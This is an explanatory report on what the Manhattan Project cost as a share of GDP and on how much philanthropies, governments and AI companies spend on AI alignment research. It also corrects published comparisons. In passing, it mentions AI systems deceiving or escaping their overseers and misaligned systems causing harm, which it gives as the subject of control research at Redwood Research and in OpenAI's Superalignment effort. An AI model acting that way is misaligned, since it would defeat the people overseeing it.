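The comparisons that follow use a range of $28 billion to $41 billion in 2026 dollars. The low end is spending to the end of 1945, adjusted by the deflator, and the high end is spending to the end of 1946, adjusted by the CPI. Where a single figure is more convenient, they use $32 billion, which covers the whole programme to the end of 1946 and adjusts each year's spending by the deflator. The range excludes the wage conversion because it prices the hours people worked rather than what they built and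 depends on a guess about wartime pay.

Price indexes don't account for economic growth. MeasuringWorth's figures imply that inflation-adjusted American output is now about 17 times its 1940 level. Some of that growth had already happened by 1944, but the economy is still many times larger than it was then. Spending $32 billion today would therefore burden the country much less than the Manhattan Project did, even though the two sums would buy about the same amount of goods and services.

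## What share of the economy did it take, and what would that share be now?

In 1944, its most expensive year, the Manhattan Project took 0.42% of American GDP. The often-quoted "0.4% of GDP" refers to that year only. The same share today would be about $138 billion. The average share over the project's five calendar years was half the 1944 figure, and the five yearly shares add up to about 1% of one year's GDP.

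### The share in each year

A share of GDP needs no price index, because spending and output are both in the dollars of the same year. The Bureau of Economic Analysis puts GDP in 1944 at $224,447 million, so the share for that year is:

$939.4 million ÷ $224,447 million = 0.42%

The table repeats this for the other years and applies each share to present GDP.

| Year | Spending ($ million) | GDP ($ billion) | Share of GDP | Same share now ($ billion) |
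|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 16.1 | 166.0 | 0.01% | 3 |
| 1943 | 344.6 | 203.1 | 0.17% | 56 |
| 1944 | 939.4 | 224.4 | 0.42% | 138 |
| 1945 | 610.3 | 228.0 | 0.27% | 88 |
| 1946 | 281.0 | 227.5 | 0.12% | 41 |
| Average per year | 438.3 | | 0.20% | 65 |
| Sum of the five years | 2,191.5 | | 0.99% | 326 |

The last column uses a GDP of $33.0 trillion. In July the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis put output in the second quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of $32.475 trillion. Its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that output then grew at an annual rate of 6.2% before adjusting for inflation, or about 1.5% in the quarter. Applying that growth to the second-quarter figure gives $32.97 trillion. The Bureau may have revised the second-quarter figure since July, but a 1% revision would change the peak-year equivalent by only $1.4 billion.

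The average depends on which years one counts. The accounts for 1942 cover only five months, and the war was over by 1946, so the average for 1943 to 1945 arguably describes the wartime effort better. That average was 0.29% of the economy, or about $94 billion a year now.

The peak depends less on the choice of dates. The most expensive twelve months, from April 1944 to March 1945, cost $946 million, hardly more than calendar 1944. Spending in August 1944, multiplied by twelve, would be 0.6% of GDP, but people don't normally measure a programme's size by its most expensive month.

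### The Congressional Research Service figures

The usual source for the 0.4% is the Congressional Research Service report of 2009, which compared the Manhattan Project with the Apollo moon programme and with federal research on energy technology. Its funding table gives these figures, with sums in billions of 2008 dollars:

| Programme | Total | Fiscal years | Average per year | Peak share of federal outlays | Peak share of GDP |
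|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | 22 | 5 | 4 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | 98 | 14 | 7 | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy technology, 1975–80 | 40 | 6 | 7 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Energy technology, 1974–2008 | 118 | 35 | 3 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took 0.4% of GDP in their peak years, but Apollo took more than twice the share of federal spending, so by that measure it was the higher priority. The federal shares differ because the government was much larger relative to the economy in wartime. The Manhattan Project took 1.0% of federal outlays, which implies that outlays were about 40% of GDP, compared with about 18% during Apollo's peak.

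The table note mistakenly puts the Manhattan Project's peak in 1946. The percentages do not fit fiscal year 1946 (July 1945 to June 1946) either. The monthly accounts that Wellerstein's commenter posted add up to $356 million for that fiscal year, or 0.16% of GDP.

Fiscal 1945 fits much better. Spending from July 1944 to June 1945 came to $857 million, or 0.38% of the average of 1944 and 1945 GDP, which rounds to 0.4%. If $857 million was also 1% of federal outlays, the government spent about $86 billion that year, which is plausible because the whole war cost about $300 billion by Wellerstein's figure. Calendar 1944 fits the GDP share equally well. Whichever year the analysts used, the 0.4% is sound but the date attached to it is wrong.

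### Treating the peak as a yearly rate

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. Several writers have since used the 0.4% to suggest how large such a programme would be.

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argue that Apollo would be a better model than the Manhattan Project. They write that both programmes consumed about 0.4% of GDP "annually", which they equate to $100 billion today. Over five years, that rate would add up to 2% of one year's GDP, twice the Manhattan Project's actual share. At present GDP, 2% would be roughly $660 billion, while the actual share would be roughly $326 billion.

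The error is larger for Apollo because the programme lasted longer. It cost a total of $19.4 billion in then-year dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service. Dividing that by total GDP from 1960 to 1973 gives an average share of about 0.16%.

The $100 billion figure is also a little low. It is 0.4% of a $25 trillion economy, a size the United States passed in early 2022. When the article appeared in April 2025, GDP was about $30 trillion, and 0.4% of that was $120 billion. The difference may be due to rounding.

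The Congressional Research Service made a related mistake. It wrote that energy research would have to rise from 0.1% of GDP to 0.4% to match the peaks of the other two programmes, but 0.1% was the share in 1980, when energy research peaked. In 2008 the programme received about $3 billion in an economy of $14.8 trillion, or 0.02%. Reaching 0.4% would have taken $59 billion, about twenty times the 2008 budget, rather than the fourfold increase its figures imply.

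### Dividing the whole cost by one year's GDP

*Just how much are we spending on AI?*, by the venture capitalist Tunguz, includes a table comparing spending on AI infrastructure with earlier American projects. It lists the Manhattan Project under 1945, at $36 billion and 0.9% of GDP. In his method note, Tunguz describes every figure as spending in a single peak year, but $36 billion is close to the cost of the whole wartime project in today's consumer prices. The peak year alone would be about half that.

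The percentage has the same problem. Dividing the usual round figure of $2 billion by 1945 GDP gives 0.88%, which matches his 0.9%. But the project's spending in 1945 was 0.27% of GDP, so the table's figure is more than three times the actual share for that year.

Tunguz estimates AI infrastructure at 1.6% of GDP, which is less than twice the table's 0.9% for the Manhattan Project but nearly four times the project's actual peak.

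A cumulative share is still a legitimate figure, though it can't be listed with annual rates. It is correct to say that the bomb cost about 1% of one year's output, spread over five years, and this is probably the easiest way to explain the total to someone who has never seen the accounts.

### Apollo and NASA

Apollo's budget is easy to confuse with NASA's, which also paid for much else in the 1960s. Apollo received $3.0 billion in fiscal 1966, its peak year. GDP averaged $780 billion over the same twelve months, based on quarterly figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, so Apollo's share was 0.38%. The Manhattan Project's share in fiscal 1945 was also 0.38%.

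Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, correctly describe 0.8% of GDP as NASA's funding at the peak of the Apollo years, but they use it as the upper benchmark for a project on the scale of "the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program", next to 0.4% for the bomb. A reader could easily conclude that Apollo took twice as large a share of the economy as the Manhattan Project, but their peak shares were about equal.

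The 0.8% may also need checking. The Congressional Research Service puts NASA's total funding in fiscal 1966 at $4.5 billion, or 0.6% of GDP, but that total may leave out part of the agency. Tunguz lists "Apollo" at 0.7% for 1966. That would be $5.7 billion, nearly twice Apollo's actual funding, so his figure most likely covers all of NASA too. A NASA budget of about $6 billion would fit both his figure and Berg and Ho's.

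### Epoch AI's $122 billion

In an analysis for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, Berg and Ho convert the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP (0.4%) into about $122 billion a year. This implies a GDP of $30.5 trillion, which was right for mid-2025. The economy has since grown, so 0.4% would now be $132 billion, and the unrounded 0.42% would be $138 billion.

They estimated how large a training run the United States could carry out by the end of 2027 if the government pooled the country's AI chips and invested at the rate of the great national projects. Their answer was about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. All of the spending would go toward AI capabilities, so the estimate is not a budget for alignment.

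Berg and Ho based that answer on the NASA benchmark of $244 billion a year for three years, not on the $122 billion. They assumed that 80% of the money would go to hardware, that each dollar would buy 30% more computing power every year, and that the chips would run for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed. That gave 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. A separate estimate, based on the growth of Nvidia's chip sales, gave about 3 × 10²⁹.

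Three years at $244 billion comes to $732 billion, or 2.4% of a year's GDP. The Manhattan Project's three largest years add up to 0.86%. The "AI Manhattan Project" in this scenario would therefore take nearly three times as much of the economy as the original over the same length of time. The estimate of computing power still holds, because it depends only on the dollar amount. But using the $122 billion as a target for alignment would mean borrowing a peak-year figure from an analysis of how many chips a government could buy.

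### What a share of GDP measures

Other things being equal, a government that spends 0.4% of GDP on a project wants it more than one that spends 0.04%, so the share indicates priority as well as the burden on the country. But wartime and peacetime shares are hard to compare this way, because moving money from one weapon to another during a war is politically much easier than finding the same share of GDP in peacetime. In 1944 the United States was already spending an enormous part of its output on the war, and Wellerstein estimates that the bomb accounted for a little under 1% of the war's cost.

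At its peak, the project had 125,310 employees, about 0.2% of an American labour force that Wellerstein puts at 53 to 56 million. That is half its share of GDP, probably because the count leaves out people elsewhere who made the machinery and materials the project bought. Turnover was so high that contractors made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, equal to just over 1% of the labour force if each hire was a different person.

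The goods and labour the Manhattan Project bought in its peak year would cost about $14 billion today, while the same share of GDP would be about $138 billion. The second figure is larger because it reflects growth in the whole economy, not just in prices. Since 1944, GDP in dollars has grown about 147-fold, while the GDP deflator has risen only about 15-fold.

Today, $138 billion would buy roughly ten times as much concrete, machinery and electricity as the Manhattan Project's budget could in 1944. Labour has become more expensive relative to goods, but on the rough wage conversion the money would still pay for nearly four times as many hours of factory work. A proposal to spend 0.4% of GDP, "as we did on the bomb", would therefore fund a much larger project while taking the same share of the economy.

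Alignment is nearly all research, so the whole Manhattan Project is a generous benchmark for it. The project's accounts that were mainly for research total $170.7 million, or 0.08% of GDP in 1944. The same share now would be about $25 billion, or roughly $7 billion a year over the 41 months those accounts cover. The total could be anywhere from $18 billion to $41 billion, depending on what counted as research. Buying the same goods and services today would cost about a tenth of the $25 billion.

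## How much do philanthropies and governments spend on alignment?

Philanthropies awarded roughly $500 million for AI safety in 2025 and will probably award at least twice that in 2026. Only part of this money goes to alignment research, and recipients will spend much of it in later years. A cautious estimate that accounts for both is about $115 million of philanthropic spending on alignment research in 2025 and $260 million in 2026. Government spending, estimated the same way, is about a twentieth as much. These figures exclude what AI companies spend on their own researchers.

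The field was tiny until recently. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, cites an estimate of $9 million for all of AI safety in 2017. McAleese built the estimate from funders' grant databases and removed transfers between funders. That method is still a good model, but the overview is now too old for current totals.

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. It mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding". Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.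 These figures exclude its biosecurity grants, which total more than $150 million so far in 2026.

McAleese put the same funder's AI safety grants at about $46 million in 2023. They have since grown around twentyfold, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same categories.

The 2025 figure is uncertain. The grants on Coefficient Giving's website for its two most relevant funds total about $400 million for that year. One of those funds covers other global catastrophic risks as well as AI, and the difference between this total and the 2025 figure may also include policy work.

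All of these sums are commitments, and the biggest grants are spread over several years. Coefficient Giving describes a grant of more than $70 million over two years, or about $35 million a year, to Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to stop AI systems from deceiving or escaping their overseers. Epoch AI, the institute behind the estimate of an "AI Manhattan Project", receives $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes Redwood as running on a $36 million grant, which could be one year's share of the larger sum or an earlier grant.

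A simple model gives an idea of how far payments lag behind commitments. Suppose Coefficient Giving pays out each year's commitments in three equal parts, starting in the year of the award:

- Paid in 2025: (46 + 168 + 351) ÷ 3 = $188 million
- Paid in 2026: (168 + 351 + 1,000) ÷ 3 = $506 million

If Coefficient Giving paid out its commitments over two years instead, the results would be $260 million and $676 million. Many small grants probably last a year or less, which would raise the payments. But Coefficient Giving made about a third of its expected 2026 commitments in August, and much of that money will not reach researchers until 2027. Either way, the $1 billion is well above what grantees will receive from it this year. The gap exists because commitments are growing fast, and would close if they levelled off.

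### The grant to Resolution

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving granted $160 million to Resolution (previously called Sequent), a new organisation led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving. The grant is Coefficient Giving's largest for AI safety so far, and one of the few large sums in the field that is clearly for alignment alone. Resolution plans to combine mathematical theory with experiments and to automate part of the research with AI. Much of the budget will go on salaries well above those at universities and other nonprofits, and on computing power, though Resolution plans no large training runs.

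Of the $160 million grant, $108 million is unconditional. Resolution will receive the other $52 million if it hires successfully and needs the computing power. A total for 2026 could count the full grant or, more cautiously, count only the $108 million and mention the rest in a note.

Resolution's announcement gives no end date for the grant, so the annual rate is unclear. If spent over three years, the unconditional part would come to $36 million a year and the whole grant to $53 million. Over two years, the rates would be $54 million and $80 million.

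### How much of the money is for alignment?

Coefficient Giving does not publish a separate figure for alignment. Its AI category also includes security, such as preventing the theft of models, and fieldbuilding, which means training and recruiting people.

The grants it has described give a rough lower bound of $240 million for alignment, or 24% of the expected $1 billion: $160 million for Resolution, $70 million for Redwood and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. This slightly overstates alignment funding, because some of Redwood's work concerns control (keeping a misaligned system from doing harm) and mathematicians at the new institute may work on other safety problems. The total excludes Epoch's $68 million, which pays for data and forecasts about AI progress.

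Smaller alignment grants must add something to the 24%, so a third of the total is a reasonable cautious guess for 2026, and half is conceivable.

There is less evidence for 2025. Early that year, Coefficient Giving invited proposals for technical research on understanding and controlling AI, and expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months. That would be 11% of the year's commitments, but it was only one call for proposals, and the funder was willing to spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. Using a third for both years is simpler, but it may be too high for 2025.

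### The other philanthropic funders

The table gives approximate grants for AI safety, in millions of dollars. Every row includes work other than alignment, and none shows what researchers spent. The 2025 figures are mostly money awarded or directed to recipients. Nearly all the 2026 figures were still partly forecasts midway through the year.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
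| Coefficient Giving | 351 | 1,000 | Partly awarded, the rest expected by December |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | Money directed by June, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Guess from planned giving to all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | Promised |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | Midpoint of a planned $20–40 million |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | Promised |
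| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | 10 | Money raised, averaged over three years |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | Awards in the first half, doubled |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 | Promised |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | 3 | Rough estimate |
| **Total** | **505** | **1,793** | |

Longview's row needs the most care. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, so most of its figure is grants that it recommended and other people paid for. If one of those donors also reported the gift, it would appear twice. The running total on Longview's website rose by $177 million, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. Doubling that increase gives about $350 million for the year, but large donations rarely arrive at a steady rate, and a single big gift in the spring could have produced most of it.

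The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an even weaker measure of alignment spending, because the foundation does not list alignment separately. The foundation is a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, and it plans to give away $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes. Its AI safety grants come under a programme called "AI Resilience", which it describes as support for "practical technical solutions" that maximise AI's benefits and minimise its risks. The programme covers model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

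Much of the OpenAI Foundation's giving so far has nothing to do with safety. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announces more than $125 million for life-science datasets. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists another $50 million for 163 American nonprofits, including arts groups and local newsrooms. A reader who saw only the $1 billion figure, and knew that the foundation came out of an AI company, could easily mistake that sum for AI safety funding.

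Even funders that focus on AI risk pay for a lot besides alignment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, whose priorities include liability laws, certification of data centres and speed limits on AI development. Macroscopic focuses on misuse of AI, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. Schmidt Sciences has a safety programme that is closer to alignment and funds academic research, but most of its wider AI budget goes to beneficial uses of AI and improving capabilities.

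### Money expected from share listings

Philanthropic funding could soon be far larger. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. At the listing valuation, 5% of the company is worth $75 billion, more than twice the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's prices.

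This money has been promised to charity in general but not yet awarded. Nobody has said how much will go to AI safety or when.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Stan notes that the projection comes from a model and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI completing their listings.

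The share of that money that would go to AI safety is unknown. By McAleese's count, about 12% of everything Open Philanthropy had given away up to 2024 went to AI safety. The same share of $40 billion would be $4.8 billion a year. But Open Philanthropy was unusually interested in AI, and typical new donors may prefer universities and hospitals. A 1% share would be $400 million a year, less than Coefficient Giving alone now commits. Anthropic's staff probably care more about AI safety than most rich people do, so 1% seems low, but there is no good basis yet for choosing a figure between 1% and 12%.

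The projection also depends on share prices. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how exposed the field would be if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. Chen, who founded the grant platform Manifund, suspects that established donors such as Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth in AI. One commenter thought such a crash was at least 10% likely. An 80% fall would cut the value of Anthropic's pledge from $75 billion to $15 billion. The estimates for 2026 leave this money out because so much is undecided.

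### Double counting

When one funder pays another, the same dollar appears in both organisations' figures. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, has historically received about half its money from Open Philanthropy. McAleese therefore subtracted Open Philanthropy's grants to the fund before adding the two funders' figures.

Money can pass through several funds before it reaches a researcher. Lightcone Commons, a fund that started in 2026, takes money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund. A dollar of Moskovitz's could pass from Coefficient Giving to the Long-Term Future Fund, then to Lightcone Commons, and finally to a researcher. Adding up all three funds' grants would count that dollar three times. Resolution's budget creates a small double-counting problem too, since the organisation will pass some of its base grant on to other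 alignment researchers.

Among the funders in the table, Lightcone Commons, Manifund, BlueDot and the Long-Term Future Fund depend partly or wholly on other donors. Together they account for $33 million of the $1,793 million for 2026, so removing all four would lower the total by less than 2%.

The error is much larger if someone adds grantees' income to funders' grants. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters, and all three are already in the table. Adding the incomes of FAR.AI, Resolution, Redwood and Epoch to the funders' totals would double-count about $300 million.

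The safest rule is to count money once, when it leaves its original owner, so a company's donation to a government fund is company spending and a philanthropy's donation to a government programme is philanthropic spending.

### Weiss-Blatt's $2.879 billion

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the AI safety movement, has produced the most ambitious public totals, with a figure of more than $1 billion in late 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, used this research to argue that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured. The donors Weiss-Blatt named include Moskovitz, Tallinn, Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Many of the recipients campaign for strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI, so even an accurate total would not measure spending on alignment research.

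Weiss-Blatt's October 2026 map comes to $2.879 billion. The total combines past grants with transfers between organisations, recommendations to donors and projections of future giving. Each can be a legitimate figure, but they measure different things.

Past grants are the most reliable evidence, but the totals cover many years. McAleese counted about $336 million of AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy between 2017 and 2024, an average of about $42 million a year. Some awards never reached their recipients. FTX's charitable fund awarded about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, but after the exchange went bankrupt that November, recipients had to return many of the later donations.

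Money transferred from one funder to another gets counted twice, and so does a recommended grant when a list includes both the adviser and the donor. A donor may also decline to follow a recommendation, and actual spending may be higher or lower than projected.

Some of the figures above add up to a similar total. Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2024 to 2026 ($1,519 million), Longview's extrapolated $350 million and the OpenAI Foundation's planned $1 billion for all causes sum to $2,869 million. This sum is an illustration, not a reconstruction of Weiss-Blatt's map, and the two totals are close by coincidence. It includes money that grantees will receive in 2027 or later, half a year of donations that may never happen, and funding for Alzheimer's research. It is about eleven times the cautious estimate of what philanthropies paid for alignment research in 2026.

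A total that covers several years and includes campaigning is still a reasonable measure of how much money has supported a political movement, as long as it counts each dollar only once.

### The Alignment Project

The clearest example of government-led spending on alignment is the Alignment Project, a British fund that combines public, company and charitable money. It began in July 2025 with just over £15 million, and new partners added £12 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed in the first round. The average award was about £450,000.

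The £27 million is worth about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution. This is not Britain's annual spending on alignment, for two reasons.

Much of the fund's money does not come from the British government. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the company's grant at $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, a fifth of the fund. The other £21.4 million comes from fifteen backers, only about six of which are public bodies. Two of the others, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, are also in the table of philanthropies.

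The fund may also be a one-off. When UK AISI announced the grants in February 2026, it said applications for another round would open in the summer. But according to the project's current website, UK AISI is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Without a second round, the £27 million covers the whole life of the projects.

It is unclear what the $1 million headline figure for Canada's part covers. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four projects that will each receive $165,000 for one year, presumably in Canadian dollars. That comes to $660,000, or $1.32 million if all four continue for a possible second year. The headline figure may also include computing or administration. CIFAR, the research institute that runs the programme, has both government and private funders.

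### Government institutes

Governments spend more on their AI institutes than on alignment grants, but most of that money pays for work other than alignment. In April 2023, the UK government announced £100 million for a taskforce that later became the UK AI Security Institute. The institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and studies both misuse and alignment. It says it has recruited more than 100 technical staff.

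McAleese's method for estimating the cost of safety teams can be applied to that staff. McAleese uses the rule of thumb that an employee's full cost is about twice their salary, after finding ratios of 1.6 and 3.3 in the tax returns of two research nonprofits. Assuming an average salary of £100,000, 100 technical staff would cost about £20 million ($27 million) a year. Heavy use of computing power would raise this figure. A generous upper limit is the full £100 million ($134 million) in a single year.

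Other countries' institutes are smaller. Canada's 2024 budget provided C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute, about US$7 million a year. In the United States, Congress allowed up to $10 million in fiscal 2024 for the body that is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American centre mainly tests models and develops standards, and the European Union's AI Office mainly enforces the EU's AI law. Both count as AI safety, but little of what they do is alignment research. (The Canadian institute and the American centre share the acronym CAISI, so their budgets are easy to confuse.)

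Science agencies also fund some safety research. The US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme for 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy, as McAleese points out, so the government contributed $15 million, or $7.5 million a year.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, the largest American government programme that people liken to the Manhattan Project, is meant to speed up science with AI, not to fund alignment. The White House announced it in November 2025, initially without a defined budget. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a congressional committee that the government would put $5 billion into AI for science. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the money will pay for research awards, datasets and facilities.

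For example, a project that uses AI to design a new material may benefit from a reliable model, but its budget pays for materials science. Some researchers might use a Genesis grant to study alignment, but the programme's stated purpose gives no reason to expect that many will.

The $5 billion may not be an increase in public spending on science either. It will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and Kratsios told the same hearing that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. The $5 billion is about ten times what philanthropies awarded for all of AI safety in 2025, so counting it as alignment money would be a much larger error than any double counting.

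### Low and high estimates

| Group and year | Low ($ million) | High ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropies, 2025 | 115 | 550 |
| Philanthropies, 2026 | 260 | 1,800 |
| Governments, 2025 | 5 | 200 |
| Governments, 2026 | 12 | 200 |

The low figures are estimates of payments for alignment research during the year. For philanthropies, they count a third of the money as alignment funding. The 2025 estimate is $114 million, based on payments of $188 million from Coefficient Giving and $154 million from the other funders. The 2026 estimate is $259 million, based on payments of $506 million from Coefficient Giving and $177 million from Longview, with the remaining funders kept at their 2025 level and the OpenAI Foundation left out. If half of the money went to alignment, the estimates would rise to about $170 million for 2025 and $390 million for 2026.

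The high figures cover all of AI safety and count commitments in full. The 2025 figure therefore uses the $400 million from Coefficient Giving's website instead of its narrower figure of $351 million. The 2026 figure includes every forecast in the table, even the weak ones for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. It would fall to about $1.4 billion if Longview directed nothing after June and the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety.

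The government estimates are much rougher. The low figure for 2025 assumes that the UK institute had about twenty alignment researchers at £200,000 each, or $5 million in all. The low figure for 2026 adds $7 million from the Alignment Project, assuming that public bodies supplied half of the money that did not come from OpenAI and that researchers will receive it over two years. The high figure is the sum of the $134 million ceiling for the UK, $17 million for the United States and Canada, and about $50 million for the EU, other national institutes and science agencies. The $50 million is a guess, but even if it were doubled, the high government estimates for both years would be well below the high estimates for philanthropies.

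## How much do AI companies spend on alignment?

AI companies will probably spend around $500 million on alignment research in 2026, though both $150 million and $2 billion are plausible. Including all their AI safety work might triple the $500 million estimate. These are outside estimates, because none of the large developers appears to publish what it spends on alignment or on safety as a whole.

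### What the companies disclose

An obvious place to look is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public. Its cover describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI, but this duty sets no minimum for alignment spending. The ten main lessons that Mowshowitz (2026) drew from the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* cover the company's cash, profits and computing contracts, but not a safety budget. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic is downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company that is selling shares has a reason to do this, so silence about safety spending is poor evidence that it spends little.

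OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's investment in alignment research as aggressive but gives no sum. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron. The headline figures, which *Anthropic, Adding It Up* repeats, are revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and they do not list safety spending separately.

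Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose accounts also cover search and advertising. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, describe tests and results rather than budgets. Future annual reports may not reveal much about alignment spending either, because American accounting rules require companies to disclose their total research and development costs but not what the research was for.

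### Staff numbers times cost per person

The simplest way to estimate the spending is to multiply the number of alignment staff by the cost of employing each one. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese did this for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, and estimated a total of $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million.

That figure is now far out of date, as it assumes that Anthropic has 164 employees. It was probably too low even when it was new. McAleese estimated that OpenAI had 5 to 20 people working on safety, but a single OpenAI safety team still had about 25 members when the company disbanded it in May 2024, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). McAleese also suspected that the estimate left out a lot of computing costs, because companies like OpenAI probably use far more computing than the nonprofits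 whose costs McAleese used.

It is therefore better to count computing separately. Take a company with 100 alignment researchers:

- Pay: $600,000 each (assumed)
- Payroll taxes and benefits, at McAleese's 30% of pay: $180,000
- Computing: $1,000,000 each (assumed)
- Cost per researcher: $1,780,000
- Cost of 100 researchers: $178 million

At an illustrative price of $3 an hour per AI chip, $1 million would rent 38 chips for a year. Some experiments need far more chips, while a theorist may need almost none.

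| Change in assumptions | Cost per researcher ($ million) | Cost of 100 researchers ($ million) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.78 | 178 | |
| Pay doubles | 2.56 | 256 | 44% |
| Computing doubles | 2.78 | 278 | 56% |
| Both double | 3.56 | 356 | 100% |

Estimates of pay could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because AI companies pay their researchers partly in shares. Suppose a researcher receives shares worth $200,000 and the price rises fivefold before she can sell them. The company's accounts would normally record a cost of $200,000, but she ends up with $1 million, and a rival may have to match that to hire her. The accounting cost is the better figure for estimating a past budget, but the cost of hiring someone similar matters more when planning a new one.

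Staff numbers go out of date quickly. Fortune (2024) named eight researchers who had left OpenAI's work on the safety of artificial general intelligence, besides the two heads of the disbanded team. Some people also split their time between alignment and products, so their job titles don't show how much of their salaries to count as alignment spending.

### Shares of computing power and of budgets

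Another method is to multiply a company's spending on research computing by the share that goes to alignment. If a company spends $10 billion on research computing, a 1% share is $100 million and a 5% share is $500 million.

Outsiders have to guess both numbers. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. But that included about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue (the cost of delivering its products), so a good part of the money paid for serving customers rather than for research.

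The third method applies a percentage to the whole research budget. It needs less detail about computing, but the published totals again include more than research. One per cent of OpenAI's 2025 costs is $340 million. According to Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. That implies costs of about $15 billion in the quarter, or $60 billion a year, 1% of which is $600 million.

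Even a small percentage of a company's costs can thus pay for an implausibly large number of alignment researchers. If Anthropic devoted 3% of its costs to alignment, it would spend $1.8 billion a year, enough for about 1,000 researchers at the costs assumed above. The 100 researchers in the example would account for only 0.3%.

Computing contracts are an even worse basis for this calculation. Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, but that total covers several years, and much of it will presumably go to serving customers.

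### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. The company promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

OpenAI's pledge was smaller than it sounded, because the 20% applied only to the computing power it had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, and the company used 100 units in the first year and tripled its use each year after that, it would use 4,000 units over the four years. The promised 20 units would be 0.5% of that total.

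OpenAI did not explain how it would calculate the share. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it in the final year. Even on the most generous of these readings, 20 units every year, the team would have received 80 of the 4,000 units, or 2%.

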